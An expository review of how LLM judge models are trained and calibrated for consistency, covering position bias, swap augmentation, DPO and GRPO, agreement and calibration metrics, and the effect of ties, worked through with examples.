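# Calibrating LLM judge models for consistency after supervised training

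## How judge models are trained and what calibration adds

A judge model is a large language model (LLM) that grades the outputs of other models. It receives a question, one or two answers and some criteria, and produces a score or a verdict, often with a short written critique. Developers use judge models because human graders are slow and expensive, and because older automatic metrics, which mostly count overlapping words, miss much of what makes an open-ended answer good. Some judges are general-purpose models with a suitable prompt, while others are smaller models trained specifically to grade.

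Besides evaluation, a judge can supply the reward while another model is in training, and it can check candidate answers when a system uses extra computation on a single question (Singh, Xu and colleagues, *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, 2025). In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that do legal research, a single LLM judge assigns every score. Three attorneys and three candidate judges first marked the same 341 rubric items. The attorneys matched their own majority verdict on 83.4% of items, a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.644, while the three models reached kappas between 0.708 and 0.726.

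Judges that do well on average can still contradict themselves. A judge may pick the first of two answers, then pick the other when their order is swapped. It may rate one answer 7 and another 5, then choose the lower-rated one in a direct comparison. In *J4R*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared 11 judges on four benchmarks and found that they kept the same preference after a swap far less often on hard reasoning problems than on chat and summaries. Most of these judges had already been trained to grade.

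### Ratings, comparisons and the first trained judges

In a pointwise rating, the judge scores one answer, say from 1 to 5, or gives it a label such as "meets the requirement". In a pairwise comparison, it sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Singh and colleagues call pairwise comparison the dominant way to use LLM judges, and write it as a mapping from a question and two responses, (Q, R₁, R₂), to a verdict V with an optional explanation C.

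Ranking ten answers takes ten ratings but 45 pairwise comparisons, or 90 if the judge sees every pair in both orders. Comparisons can also be sensitive to the order of the answers, which isn't a problem when the judge rates a single answer. But ratings are harder to give well because the judge has no second answer to compare against.

The early trained judges, from 2023 and 2024, learned by imitation. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) built *PandaLM* as an inexpensive way to choose training settings for other models. They had GPT-3.5 compare pairs of answers, then trained a LLaMA model to reproduce its verdicts ("1", "2" or "Tie") and reasons. GPT-3.5 often changed its verdict when the answers swapped places, so they removed those examples, leaving 300,000.

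Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Prometheus*, built a pointwise judge instead. Their training set holds 100,000 responses with GPT-4 feedback, 20,000 for each score from 1 to 5, so that the judge would not learn to favour a common score. The model reads a custom rubric and a reference answer, writes its feedback and then gives a score. Across 45 rubrics those scores correlated at 0.897 with human ratings, against 0.882 for GPT-4. (A 2024 successor, Prometheus 2, merged the weights of a rating judge and a comparison judge.)

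Position bias is the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) tested for it using pairs of similar answers that GPT-3.5 had written to the same question. Every judge in that test showed strong position bias, and most favoured the first answer. The first remedy, described in the survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), was to run the judge twice with the answers swapped and record a tie if the two verdicts conflicted. This doubles the cost of judging and, because the model is unchanged, leaves the judge as biased as before.

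Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023), in *JudgeLM*, addressed position bias during training. Their data consist of GPT-4 judgments that score both answers in a pair and give reasons. For swap augmentation, they copy each example, swap the two answers and their scores, and add the copy to the training set. They tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model with 3,500 training examples. Without the copies, the judge kept its verdict after a swap on 73.45% of pairs, a measure called order consistency. It favored whichever answer came first on 19.83% and whichever came second on 6.72%. With the copies, order consistency rose to 78.89%.

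Agreement with the reference labels rose only slightly, from 75.87% to 76.51%. The same model trained on 10,000 examples without swapping reached almost the same consistency (78.25%) but higher agreement (78.89%). Training on swapped copies apparently made the model more consistent without improving its judgement much.

### What the training loss leaves out

All of these judges come from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given judgments token by token, a token being a word or part of a word. For a prompt x and a target judgment τ of S tokens, Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, write the loss as

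$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log P_\theta(\tau_t \mid x, \tau_{1:t-1})\right]$$

Here P_θ is the probability that the model gives to the next token, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The loss is small when the model gives the target judgment a high probability. The loss over the training set is an average of separate terms, one for each example. A pair in its original order and its swapped copy are separate examples, so no term contains both. Xu and colleagues' main objection to swap augmentation is that the model is therefore trained on the two copies as unrelated samples.

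For example, two judges might each compare the same pair of answers, with a known winner, in both orders. At the token that states the verdict, the first judge gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.4 in the other. The second gives it 0.6 in both orders.

| | Loss, original order | Loss, swapped order | Total | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge (0.9 and 0.4) | 0.105 | 0.916 | 1.02 | right, then wrong |
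| Second judge (0.6 and 0.6) | 0.511 | 0.511 | 1.02 | right both times |

The totals are identical, since 0.9 × 0.4 and 0.6 × 0.6 both equal 0.36. Only the first judge changes its verdict, but the loss does not reflect this difference.

Balance does lower the loss somewhat. If the first judge moved both probabilities to their average, 0.65, its total loss would fall to 0.86, which may be part of why swapped copies help at all. But raising 0.4 to 0.47 and leaving 0.9 unchanged would lower the loss by the same amount, and the verdict would still flip. SFT links ratings and comparisons even more loosely. A training set may contain a score for each of two answers and a verdict between them, but SFT treats these as unrelated texts to imitate. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue that developers have mostly assumed consistency would emerge by itself rather than making it an explicit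 aim of training.

However, a judge that fitted every label perfectly, in both orders and both formats, would also be perfectly consistent on those items, provided the labels agree with each other. A consistency term therefore matters only on items the judge cannot fit because they are too hard, too ambiguous or too unlike its training data. Results from Zhu and colleagues fit this pattern. Without any swap augmentation, their 7-billion-parameter judge rose from 73.45% to 82.62% order consistency as its training set grew from 3,500 to 100,000 examples, and a 33-billion-parameter judge reached 87.93%. Agreement with the labels also rose, to 83.71% for the smaller judge and 90.06% for the larger. Larger models and more data thus provide a good deal of the improvement that a consistency term would, at least on everyday prompts that resemble the training set.

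Further SFT can make a judge less consistent on harder material. Xu and colleagues gave the judge CompassJudger-7B more SFT on reasoning problems, with critiques from Llama-3.1-70B as targets. On JudgeBench, a benchmark of 350 pairs with exactly one correct answer each, order consistency fell from 68.86% to 62.86%, and the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders fell from 49.14% to 42.86%. On the 1,483 pairs of ReasoningJudgeBench, consistency fell by more than 11 points. Xu and colleagues suspect that the choice of teacher model caused the decline, because its critiques are unlike those CompassJudger would write and its ability limits what the student can learn. The experiment therefore does not isolate the effect of training without a link between the two orders, but it is evidence against expecting more SFT on relevant data to reliably improve consistency.

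### Three meanings of "calibration"

Researchers call many later repairs "calibration", and they use the word for at least three different things.

One kind of consistency is the judge's agreement with itself. Its verdict should stay the same when the two answers are swapped, and its ratings of the individual answers should agree with its comparison of them. Yang and colleagues pursue both. This definition doesn't require agreement with human judgments, so a judge could meet it by always preferring the longer answer, even though it would often be wrong.

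Calibration can also align a judge's scores with a human scale. A judge may rank answers sensibly and still give 8s where people give 6s. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) addresses this problem for benchmarks that change their judge, since the new judge's scores can't be reliably compared with human scores or with those of earlier judges. It proposes rescaling the new judge's scores so that their mean and standard deviation match those of the human scores on an anchor set, a small collection of items scored by both. Suppose the judge's scores on the anchor set average 8 with a standard deviation of 1, while the human scores average 6 with a standard deviation of 2. A 9 from the judge is one standard deviation above its average, so it becomes an 8 on the human scale.

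*Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) matches ranks instead because it treats a judge's scores as ordinal, meaning that a 4 is better than a 3 but not by any fixed amount. A score at the judge's 90th percentile is replaced with the score at the human 90th percentile. Both methods work on a judge whose weights are frozen, and neither can reverse the order of two ratings. If a judge rates answer A above answer B but picks B in a direct comparison, the contradiction remains after the correction.

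The remaining sense is the statistician's, and concerns probabilities. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) traces it to work by Dawid in 1982 and to later methods, such as Platt scaling and temperature scaling, that adjust a model's probabilities with the help of held-out labels. Li and colleagues apply it to judges. Let Y equal 1 when a randomly chosen annotator prefers answer B, and let p(x) be the judge's stated probability of that event for the pair x. The judge is calibrated if

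$$\mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid p(x) = c\,] = c \quad \text{for every } c \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

Among all the pairs where a calibrated judge gives B a probability of 0.8, annotators should prefer B 80% of the time. SFT works against this because the usual training set records only the majority preference. If six annotators in ten prefer A, the label is "A", and SFT pushes the judge towards certainty even though the annotators were divided.

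A judge can be calibrated and give consistent answers under swapping but still be useless for choosing between answers. For example, a judge that assigns a probability of 0.5 to every pair is consistent, and it is statistically calibrated if annotators prefer B half the time overall. Matching the true preference rate on every pair is a much stronger condition, and it would force consistency as long as the order doesn't sway the annotators themselves. If 80% of them prefer one answer, the judge would have to give that answer a probability of 0.8 whether it came first or second. A judge can be calibrated on average without being consistent, because errors in the two orders can cancel out across many pairs. Some papers also use "calibration" more loosely. *Legal Research Bench* uses "judge calibration" to mean checking candidate judges against attorneys before choosing one, with no adjustment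 afterwards.

### Training beyond imitation: DPO and GRPO

Two training methods recur in proposals for repairing judges after SFT. Both can use the same data as SFT, prompts with known correct verdicts, but they also let the model learn from wrong judgments. *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the lack of wrong examples as a basic weakness of SFT, which trains the model only to copy correct ones.

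Direct preference optimization (DPO) works on pairs of outputs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed it to tune chatbots to human preferences without a separate reward model. When the model in training is a judge, the prompt x contains the question and the answers to be graded, y⁺ is a good judgment of them, and y⁻ is a bad one. The loss, averaged over all such triples, is

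$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

The model in training is π_θ, and π_ref is a frozen reference, usually a copy of the model after SFT. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β controls how closely the model must stay to the reference. Each fraction measures how much a judgment's probability has changed since training began. At the start, both fractions equal 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the good judgment and halves that of the bad one, the loss falls to 0.63 with β at 0.1. The update gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

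To build preference pairs for a judge, Wang, Xu and colleagues sampled 20 judgments per prompt from a larger model and sorted them by whether the verdict matched the known label. Their 680,000 pairs include some that train the judge to reconstruct an answer from its critique. They added the SFT loss to the DPO loss so that the judge would remain likely to produce the good judgments.

Like SFT, DPO has no loss term for a second presentation of the same two answers. It can still reduce position bias if the training data are chosen to do so. Yang and colleagues build pairs in which the preferred judgment ignores order, length and formatting, and the rejected judgment is biased by them.

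Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own outputs and learns from rewards. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. For each prompt the model writes a group of G outputs, and each output i receives a reward r_i. The method then computes how far each reward lies above or below the group's average:

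$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

This number is the group-relative advantage. Training makes the tokens of outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, with limits that keep each step small and the model close to a reference. If a judge writes four judgments on one pair, for example, three might reach the right verdict and earn a reward of 1 while the fourth earns 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right judgment gets an advantage of about +0.58 and the wrong one gets about −1.73. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the judge learns nothing from the group.

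SFT trains the model to make every token in a fixed set of texts more likely, with equal weight on each token. GRPO trains on texts the model has just written, and the reward determines whether each text is made more or less likely, and by how much. GRPO suits judging well because a program can check a verdict of "A" or "B" against the label, so nobody has to supply example critiques for the model to copy.

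Like SFT, standard GRPO still does not compare a judge's verdicts across the two orders of a pair. All the outputs in a group answer the same prompt, and swapping the pair creates a different prompt with its own group. If the judge from the earlier example sampled its verdicts at those rates, it would be right 90% of the time in one order and 40% in the other. GRPO would compare each judgment only with the average for its own order, so the calculation would not include the gap between the two orders.

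### Five proposals and two disputes

Researchers draw different conclusions from this. Xu and colleagues keep reinforcement learning but compare judgments across both answer orders, so that training takes the gap between them into account. Yang and colleagues train in three stages, using SFT to teach explicit rules, then DPO to reduce bias, then GRPO with a reward for agreement between ratings and comparisons. Li and colleagues attribute the problem to the single label and train judges to state probabilities; related methods use the distance between scores. Others improve the supervised data and see no need for a later stage. *Quantiles, Not Points* leaves the judge unchanged and corrects its scores afterwards.

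These proposals disagree on whether a more consistent judge is also a better one, and on whether calibration lasts once the models under evaluation have changed. A judge can be consistent without being good, for example by always picking the longer answer, and the small gain in agreement from swap augmentation gives some reason to doubt that consistency makes judges better in practice. On whether calibration lasts, Singh and colleagues trained judges on older, weaker models' answers to difficult mathematics problems, and every judge did worse on the answers of newer, stronger models.

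## Measuring agreement, consistency and bias

Each measure of a judge misses some kinds of failure, so the choice of measure affects which fixes appear to work. A judge can agree with people on 84% of items and still miss most of the bad answers. It can also give the same verdict every time the order of two answers is swapped by calling every pair a tie.

### Agreement with people

Raw agreement is the share of items to which the judge and people give the same label. The human label is often the majority vote of several annotators, as in *FiRE* (2026), a study of judges for machine translation. Raw agreement depends heavily on how common each label is. If people call 90% of answers good, a judge that calls every answer good agrees with them 90% of the time.

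Cohen's kappa corrects for this by estimating how much agreement would arise by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random in its own observed proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

Suppose a judge and a person each mark 100 answers as good or bad. Both say good on 82 and both say bad on 2. On 8 answers only the judge says good, and on another 8 only the person does. Raw agreement is 84%. Each rater says good 90 times, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. If both had said good on 42 and both had said bad on 42, the same 84% would give a kappa of 0.68. The attorneys in *Legal Research Bench* had almost the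 same raw agreement and a kappa of 0.644, which implies that they would have agreed about 53% of the time by chance.

Some researchers treat a low kappa as an artefact when agreement is high. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which evaluates summaries of legal reasoning, reports a kappa of −0.11 for one quality, although the ratings matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its labels are very unbalanced, and reports PABAK and Gwet's AC1 alongside raw agreement. PABAK sets chance agreement at 50% when there are two labels, and would give 0.68 in the example above. Gwet's AC1 assumes that chance agreement is low when one label dominates, and would give 0.80.

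The same 100 answers can therefore yield a score of 0.11, 0.68 or 0.80. The score of 0.11 reflects a real weakness, since the judge caught only 2 of the 10 answers that the person called bad, but 10 bad answers are too few to measure it precisely.

For scores, researchers usually report a correlation. Kendall's τ takes every pair of answers and asks whether the judge and the people rank them the same way round:

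$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Kendall's τ compares two rankings of the same answers and, when there are no ties, equals (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2), where C is the number of pairs ranked in the same order, D is the number ranked in opposite orders, and n is the number of answers. Spearman's ρ is an ordinary correlation computed on ranks instead of scores. Neither changes if the judge adds two points to every score, so neither can detect a judge that is too generous. They also give no extra weight to the top of the ranking. If a judge swaps two neighbours in a ranking of four answers, τ is 0.67 whether the swap is at the top or the bottom, though only a swap at the top changes which answer wins.

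### Agreement across answer orders

For pairwise judges, let v be the answer the judge picks, whichever slot it occupies, and let y be the correct answer. Over N pairs, each judged in both orders,

$$\text{order consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[v_i^{AB} = v_i^{BA}\right], \qquad \text{consistent accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[v_i^{AB} = v_i^{BA} = y_i\right]$$

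Each bracketed term equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. When the judge must pick a winner, every inconsistent pair is a verdict flip, meaning the judge chose the same slot both times and therefore a different answer each time.

Take a judge that is right in both orders on 50 of 100 pairs, wrong in both on 20, and flips on 30.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Order consistency | (50 + 20)/100 | 70% |
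| Verdict flips | 30/100 | 30% |
| Consistent accuracy | 50/100 | 50% |
| Accuracy averaged over both orders | (50 + 50 + 30)/200 | 65% |
| Accuracy on the consistent pairs only | 50/70 | 71% |

The judge is right in one of the two orders on a flipped pair, so average accuracy gives that pair half credit. Three papers could report the same judge as 50%, 65% or 71% accurate, depending on whether they count flipped pairs as wrong, give them half credit or exclude them. Random guessing would score 50% on order consistency and 25% on consistent accuracy. If training turned all 30 flipped pairs into consistent errors, order consistency would rise to 100%, while consistent accuracy would stay at 50% and average accuracy would fall to 50%.

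A flip rate also doesn't show which slot the judge prefers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures this preference as the distance between 0.5 and the share of verdicts for the first slot. If the 30 flips above split evenly between the slots, the measure is 0. If they all go to the first slot, that slot wins 130 of 200 verdicts and the measure is 0.15.

Across 21 judges, the values ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. If there are no ties, a value of 0.192 means the judge flipped on at least 38% of pairs, but a judge could have a value of 0.002 with almost any flip rate, because flips in opposite directions cancel out.

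If the judge gives probabilities, symmetry deviation captures the size of the gap as well as its direction:

$$\Delta = P(\text{first slot} \mid AB) + P(\text{first slot} \mid BA) - 1$$

*OSCAR* (2026) computes the same quantity from a judge's average verdicts in each order. A value of 0 means the order made no difference, a positive value means the judge favoured the first slot, and a negative value means it favoured the second. In the earlier example of two judges with the same training loss, suppose the right answer comes first in the original order. The judge that gave the right answer 0.9, then 0.4 after the swap, gave the first slot 0.9 and 0.6, so its Δ is 0.5. The judge that gave the right answer 0.6 both times has a Δ of 0.

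A pair with a small Δ can count toward the flip rate while a pair with a larger Δ does not. A judge that gives the better answer a probability of 0.55 in one order and 0.45 in the other flips its verdict with a Δ of only 0.1, while one that moves from 0.99 to 0.69 keeps its verdict with a Δ of 0.3.

Positive and negative values of Δ cancel when averaged over many pairs. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) avoids this by averaging the absolute or squared difference between the judgments in the two orders. These two measures can move in opposite directions. When judges skipped their written reasoning, the squared difference always fell, but the absolute difference sometimes rose. In those cases, large gaps had become rarer while the typical gap had grown.

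### Coherence between ratings and comparisons

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, define two measures of whether a judge's separate judgments fit together. (They also propose a correction that needs no retraining.) Let S_x and S_y be the ratings of two answers, and let C(x, y) be 1 if the judge prefers x in a direct comparison, −1 if it prefers y and 0 for a tie. Score-comparison inconsistency occurs when

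$$(S_x > S_y \wedge C \le 0)\ \vee\ (S_x < S_y \wedge C \ge 0)\ \vee\ (S_x = S_y \wedge C \ne 0)$$

The conflict ratio is the share of pairs where the judge's ratings disagree with its direct comparison. It includes outright contradictions, where the judge chooses the answer it rated lower. It also includes cases where both answers get a 4 and the comparison finds one slightly better, which may only mean that a five-point scale is coarse. With ordinary five-point ratings, the ratio was 23.32% for Llama-3.1-70B, 27.95% for GPT-4o and 36.65% for Llama-3.2-3B.

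It was 29.73% for Llama-3.1-8B and 58.75% for a Llama model of the same size tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Wang, Song and colleagues suspect that the specialized training made the model lose its ability to judge.

Their other measure concerns sets of three answers. A circular inconsistency occurs when the judge prefers x to y and y to z but doesn't prefer x to z. An inequality inconsistency occurs when it ties x with y and y with z but picks a winner between x and z. For n answers to the same question, the non-transitivity ratio is

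$$\text{NTR}_k = \frac{V_k}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

where V_k is the number of subsets of k answers that contain at least one such violation. For Llama-3.1-70B the ratio was 7.23% with k = 4 and 15.22% with k = 5, and for Llama-3.2-3B it was 32.42% and 54.69%. Much of the increase is arithmetic, because a set of four answers contains four triples and a set of five contains ten. Ratios with different k are not comparable.

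Most of the violations came from ties, and the baseline records a tie whenever the two presentation orders disagree. The ratio therefore partly measures position bias. Neither measure depends on whether the judgments are right.

### Errors in stated probabilities

Expected calibration error (ECE) estimates how far a judge's probabilities are from the rates at which people prefer each answer. It sorts the judge's predictions into M bins, for example 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on, and compares the average prediction p̄ in each bin with the observed rate ȳ:

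$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\bar{y}_m - \bar{p}_m\bigr|, \qquad \text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Bin m contains n_m items. The Brier score averages the squared error of each prediction without binning, where y_i is 1 if the annotator preferred answer B and 0 if not. Lower values are better for both measures.

Suppose annotators prefer B on half of 100 pairs. A judge that always assigns a probability of 0.5 to B being preferred has an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.25. Another judge outputs 0.9 on 50 pairs, of which B wins 80%, and 0.1 on the other 50, of which B wins 20%. This judge is overconfident, with an ECE of 0.1, but its Brier score is lower, at 0.17, and it is far more useful because it separates the pairs B is likely to win from those it is likely to lose.

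On real data, too, ECE can improve while accuracy and Brier score worsen. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical model to combine human and LLM verdicts into probabilities for a win, a loss or a tie. The model predicted expert labels with 65.3% accuracy, a Brier score of 0.515 and an ECE of 0.109. Without the LLM verdicts, accuracy fell to 43.7% and the Brier score worsened to 0.621, but ECE improved to 0.056.

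ECE also depends on the choice of bins and is noisy when the bins hold few items. The Brier score can't reach 0 when annotators disagree. If they split 60 to 40 on every pair, even a judge that predicts exactly those probabilities gets 0.24. Brier scores are therefore only comparable between judges on the same items.

### Repeated runs of the same prompt

A judge can also contradict itself when nothing has changed, because language models usually sample their output at random. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, ran GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini 50 times each on 29 pairs of answers from ten categories, including writing, coding and mathematics. Both answers in each pair were good, so the test was deliberately hard. The flip rate for a question is the share of runs that depart from the most common outcome:

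$$\text{FR} = 1 - \frac{\max(n_A, n_B, n_{\text{tie}})}{N}$$

The average flip rate was 13.6%, but the medians were 4% and 6%. Many questions never produced a flip, while 28% of questions had flip rates above 20%. Setting the sampling temperature to 0, which should remove the randomness, reduced the average to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

Yagubyan then asked how many runs a stable majority needs. One run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time, three runs reached about 90%, and 11 reached 95%. These averages include many easy questions. On the 15 questions with flip rates of at least 10%, the judges needed 15 runs to reach 90%, and even 50 were not enough for 95%. These percentages measure agreement with the judge's own majority, so a judge could be perfectly consistent but still wrong. The order of the answers also varied randomly between runs, so some of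 the flips may be due to position bias rather than chance.

Each judge also rated every answer 50 times on a ten-point scale. Intraclass correlation was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. This measure is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than noise. Repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, more than the average gap of 0.19 to 0.36 points between the two answers. Noise alone will therefore cause some conflicts between ratings and comparisons.

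Both judges are small models from OpenAI, so the figure of 11 runs may not apply to other judges. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 judges from several developers, three of them trained specifically to grade. Each judge rated the same answers ten times. Ratings matched the judge's own most common score only about 40% to 80% of the time, and the trained judges were at both ends of that range.

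### How large position bias is

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. The researchers kept the summaries close to equal length. Each judge saw 1,200 pairs in both orders and had to pick a winner each time. Reversing the order changed the verdict on 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120B, the lowest rate of the four, and on 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1, the highest.

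The position that judges favoured depended on the layout of the prompt. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first-listed summary in both orders on 52% of pairs and the second-listed summary in both orders on 1%. When the article came after them, those figures were 7% and 26%. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article.

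Zarei and colleagues also repeated identical prompts, which makes it possible to estimate how many flips are noise. A swap test alone can't separate noise from position bias. With the article last, GPT-OSS-120B changed about 15% of its verdicts between identical calls. Its flip rate after a swap was 24%, divided almost evenly between the two slots, so perhaps more than half of its apparent order sensitivity was random variation. GPT-4o-mini changed fewer than 2% of its verdicts between identical calls but flipped on 46% of swapped pairs, mostly towards the second slot, which is position bias.

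Little incoherence remained after the judges' unstable verdicts were excluded. Among sets of three summaries where a judge picked a consistent winner for each pair, at most 1.7% formed a cycle.

Zhang and colleagues estimate position bias on a scale that separates it from the quality of the answers. Let θ be the judge's preference for answer A over answer B, and β its preference for the first slot. Then

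$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = 2\theta + 2\beta \ \text{ when A is first}, \qquad 2\theta - 2\beta \ \text{ when A is second}$$

Judging a pair of answers in one order gives only the sum of θ and β, so both orders are needed to isolate β, which is a quarter of the difference between the two values. On a set of news summaries, the estimates of β were −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude-Haiku-4.5, where a negative value favours the second slot. If the two answers are equally good and ties are ignored, these estimates correspond to choosing the second answer about 55%, 76% and 99% of the time.

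The raw counts for Claude-Haiku-4.5 are similarly extreme. Its verdicts conflicted on 908 comparisons. In 794 of these it chose the second slot both times, and in one it chose the first slot both times. The prompt put the article before the summaries, so a preference for the summary next to the article would have favored the first slot. Evidently, not every judge has that preference.

Even the newest models are still inconsistent judges. In *CodeHOI* (2026), a November test of generated scenes in which hands handle objects, four current judges changed their preference on 11.7% to 20.0% of 120 pairs. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest rate, though with so few pairs its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 28%. Small older models can be much less consistent. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Llama3-8B-Instruct gave inconsistent verdicts on 76.2% of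 sampled pairs.

These rates depend as much on the pairs as on the judges. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that close pairs dominate measures of position bias, transitivity and pairwise agreement, even though mistakes on them barely affect an overall ranking. They recommend reporting results separately for close and distant pairs. Zarei and colleagues' summaries were all near-paraphrases of one another, so their flip rates probably overstate how often the same judges would flip on answers of clearly different quality.

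### Order effects in pointwise ratings

Rating one answer at a time avoids bias from the order of the answers, but the order of the possible scores in the prompt could still bias the judge. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) treat a rubric as a multiple-choice question in which the judge picks the description that fits best. They gave six open-weight judges a five-point rubric in ten different orders, with every score appearing twice in every position. A judge without position bias would choose each position 20% of the time.

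On one set of summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last option 31.4% of the time and the first only 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first option, choosing it 27.8% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B chose the two about equally often, the first 20.3% of the time and the last 21.1%.

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues then ranked four answers to each prompt, once by the average score over the ten rubric orders and once by the average of ten runs in the usual order. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, the top-ranked answer differed between the two rankings on 21% to 38% of prompts, depending on the dataset. Across all six judges, it differed on 15% to 41%. The researchers explain that reordering a rubric can raise or lower individual scores without any average tendency towards one position.

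Tied scores may also explain some of the changes. At temperature 0, a judge gives nearly the same whole-number score in every run, so several answers can tie for first place. Averaging over different orders breaks those ties.

When one prompt asks for scores on several criteria, the order of the criteria also affects the scores. The effect was statistically significant in 58 of 60 tests, and it shifted one criterion's average by as much as 0.80 points on the five-point scale.

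### How ties change the numbers

Suppose the judge may now answer "tie" when comparing the 100 pairs. It is right in both orders on 40 pairs, wrong in both on 12, and answers "tie" in both on 20. It answers "tie" in only one order on 18 pairs, and picks a different winner in each order on the other 10.

| What counts as inconsistent | Pairs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite winners | 10 of 100 | 10% |
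| Opposite winners, leaving out every pair with a tie | 10 of 62 | 16% |
| Any change of verdict, including to or from a tie | 28 of 100 | 28% |
| Anything except the same winner twice | 48 of 100 | 48% |

Researchers use several of these conventions. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests judgments about advertising in chatbot answers, counts a tie as consistent only if it remains a tie after the swap, which gives 28% here. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which compares research ideas, counts a pair as order-sensitive if either order produces a tie, which gives 48%.

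Allowing ties also changes the chance level of order consistency, which is then no longer fixed at 50% (*mimeo*, 2026). A judge that answered at random, choosing a tie 80% of the time and each slot 10% of the time, would be consistent on 66% of pairs.

Zarei and colleagues gave judges the option of answering "Equal". Judges then picked opposite winners in the two presentation orders less often in seven of eight settings, but total disagreement, which also counts a tie in only one order, rose in six. With the article first, it rose from 27.1% to 39.2% for GPT-5-mini and from 53.2% to 69.8% for DeepSeek-V3.1. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never answered "Equal", so the wording of the prompt had changed its other verdicts.

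Combining the option with a written analysis of each summary reduced disagreement in every setting where the judges scored criteria separately. But the judges then named a consistent winner in only 8.9% to 29.2% of comparisons.

Forcing a choice also hides how often the judge detects no difference. Zhang and colleagues show that a 60–40 split between A and B could come from a judge that never detects a tie, or from one that detects a tie on half the pairs and splits the rest 60–40.

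For pointwise judges, ties between ratings have an even larger effect on accuracy. Girrbach and colleagues checked whether judges gave a higher rating to the answer GPT-4 preferred than to the one it rejected. On a five-point scale, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model agreed with GPT-4 on 50.1% of pairs if ties counted as wrong and on 92.6% if they counted as right. Breaking the ties at random would give about 71%. A ten-point scale produced fewer ties, and the corresponding figures were 61.2% and 88.3%.

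Allowing ties also changes the remaining measures. A third label changes the chance agreement in kappa, and tied ranks pull the simple form of Kendall's τ towards 0. The conflict ratio counts a tie as a contradiction whenever the ratings differ. With three outcomes, the flip rate across repeated runs can exceed 50%, and it reached 56% on one of Yagubyan's questions. A Brier score summed over win, loss and tie ranges from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1. If each tie counts as half a win, a judge that always says tie has a symmetry deviation of 0.

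*JudgeProfile* (2026) measures agreement between judges only on comparisons where each judge has a clear preference that stays the same in both presentation orders. It separately reports how many comparisons meet that condition.

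## The case for reinforcement learning that links both answer orders

Consistency is a relation between two verdicts on the same pair of answers, one in each order, so some researchers conclude that the training signal has to depend on both. If the reward for one verdict doesn't depend on the other, a judge becomes consistent only by becoming right in both orders, which it often fails to do on hard pairs.

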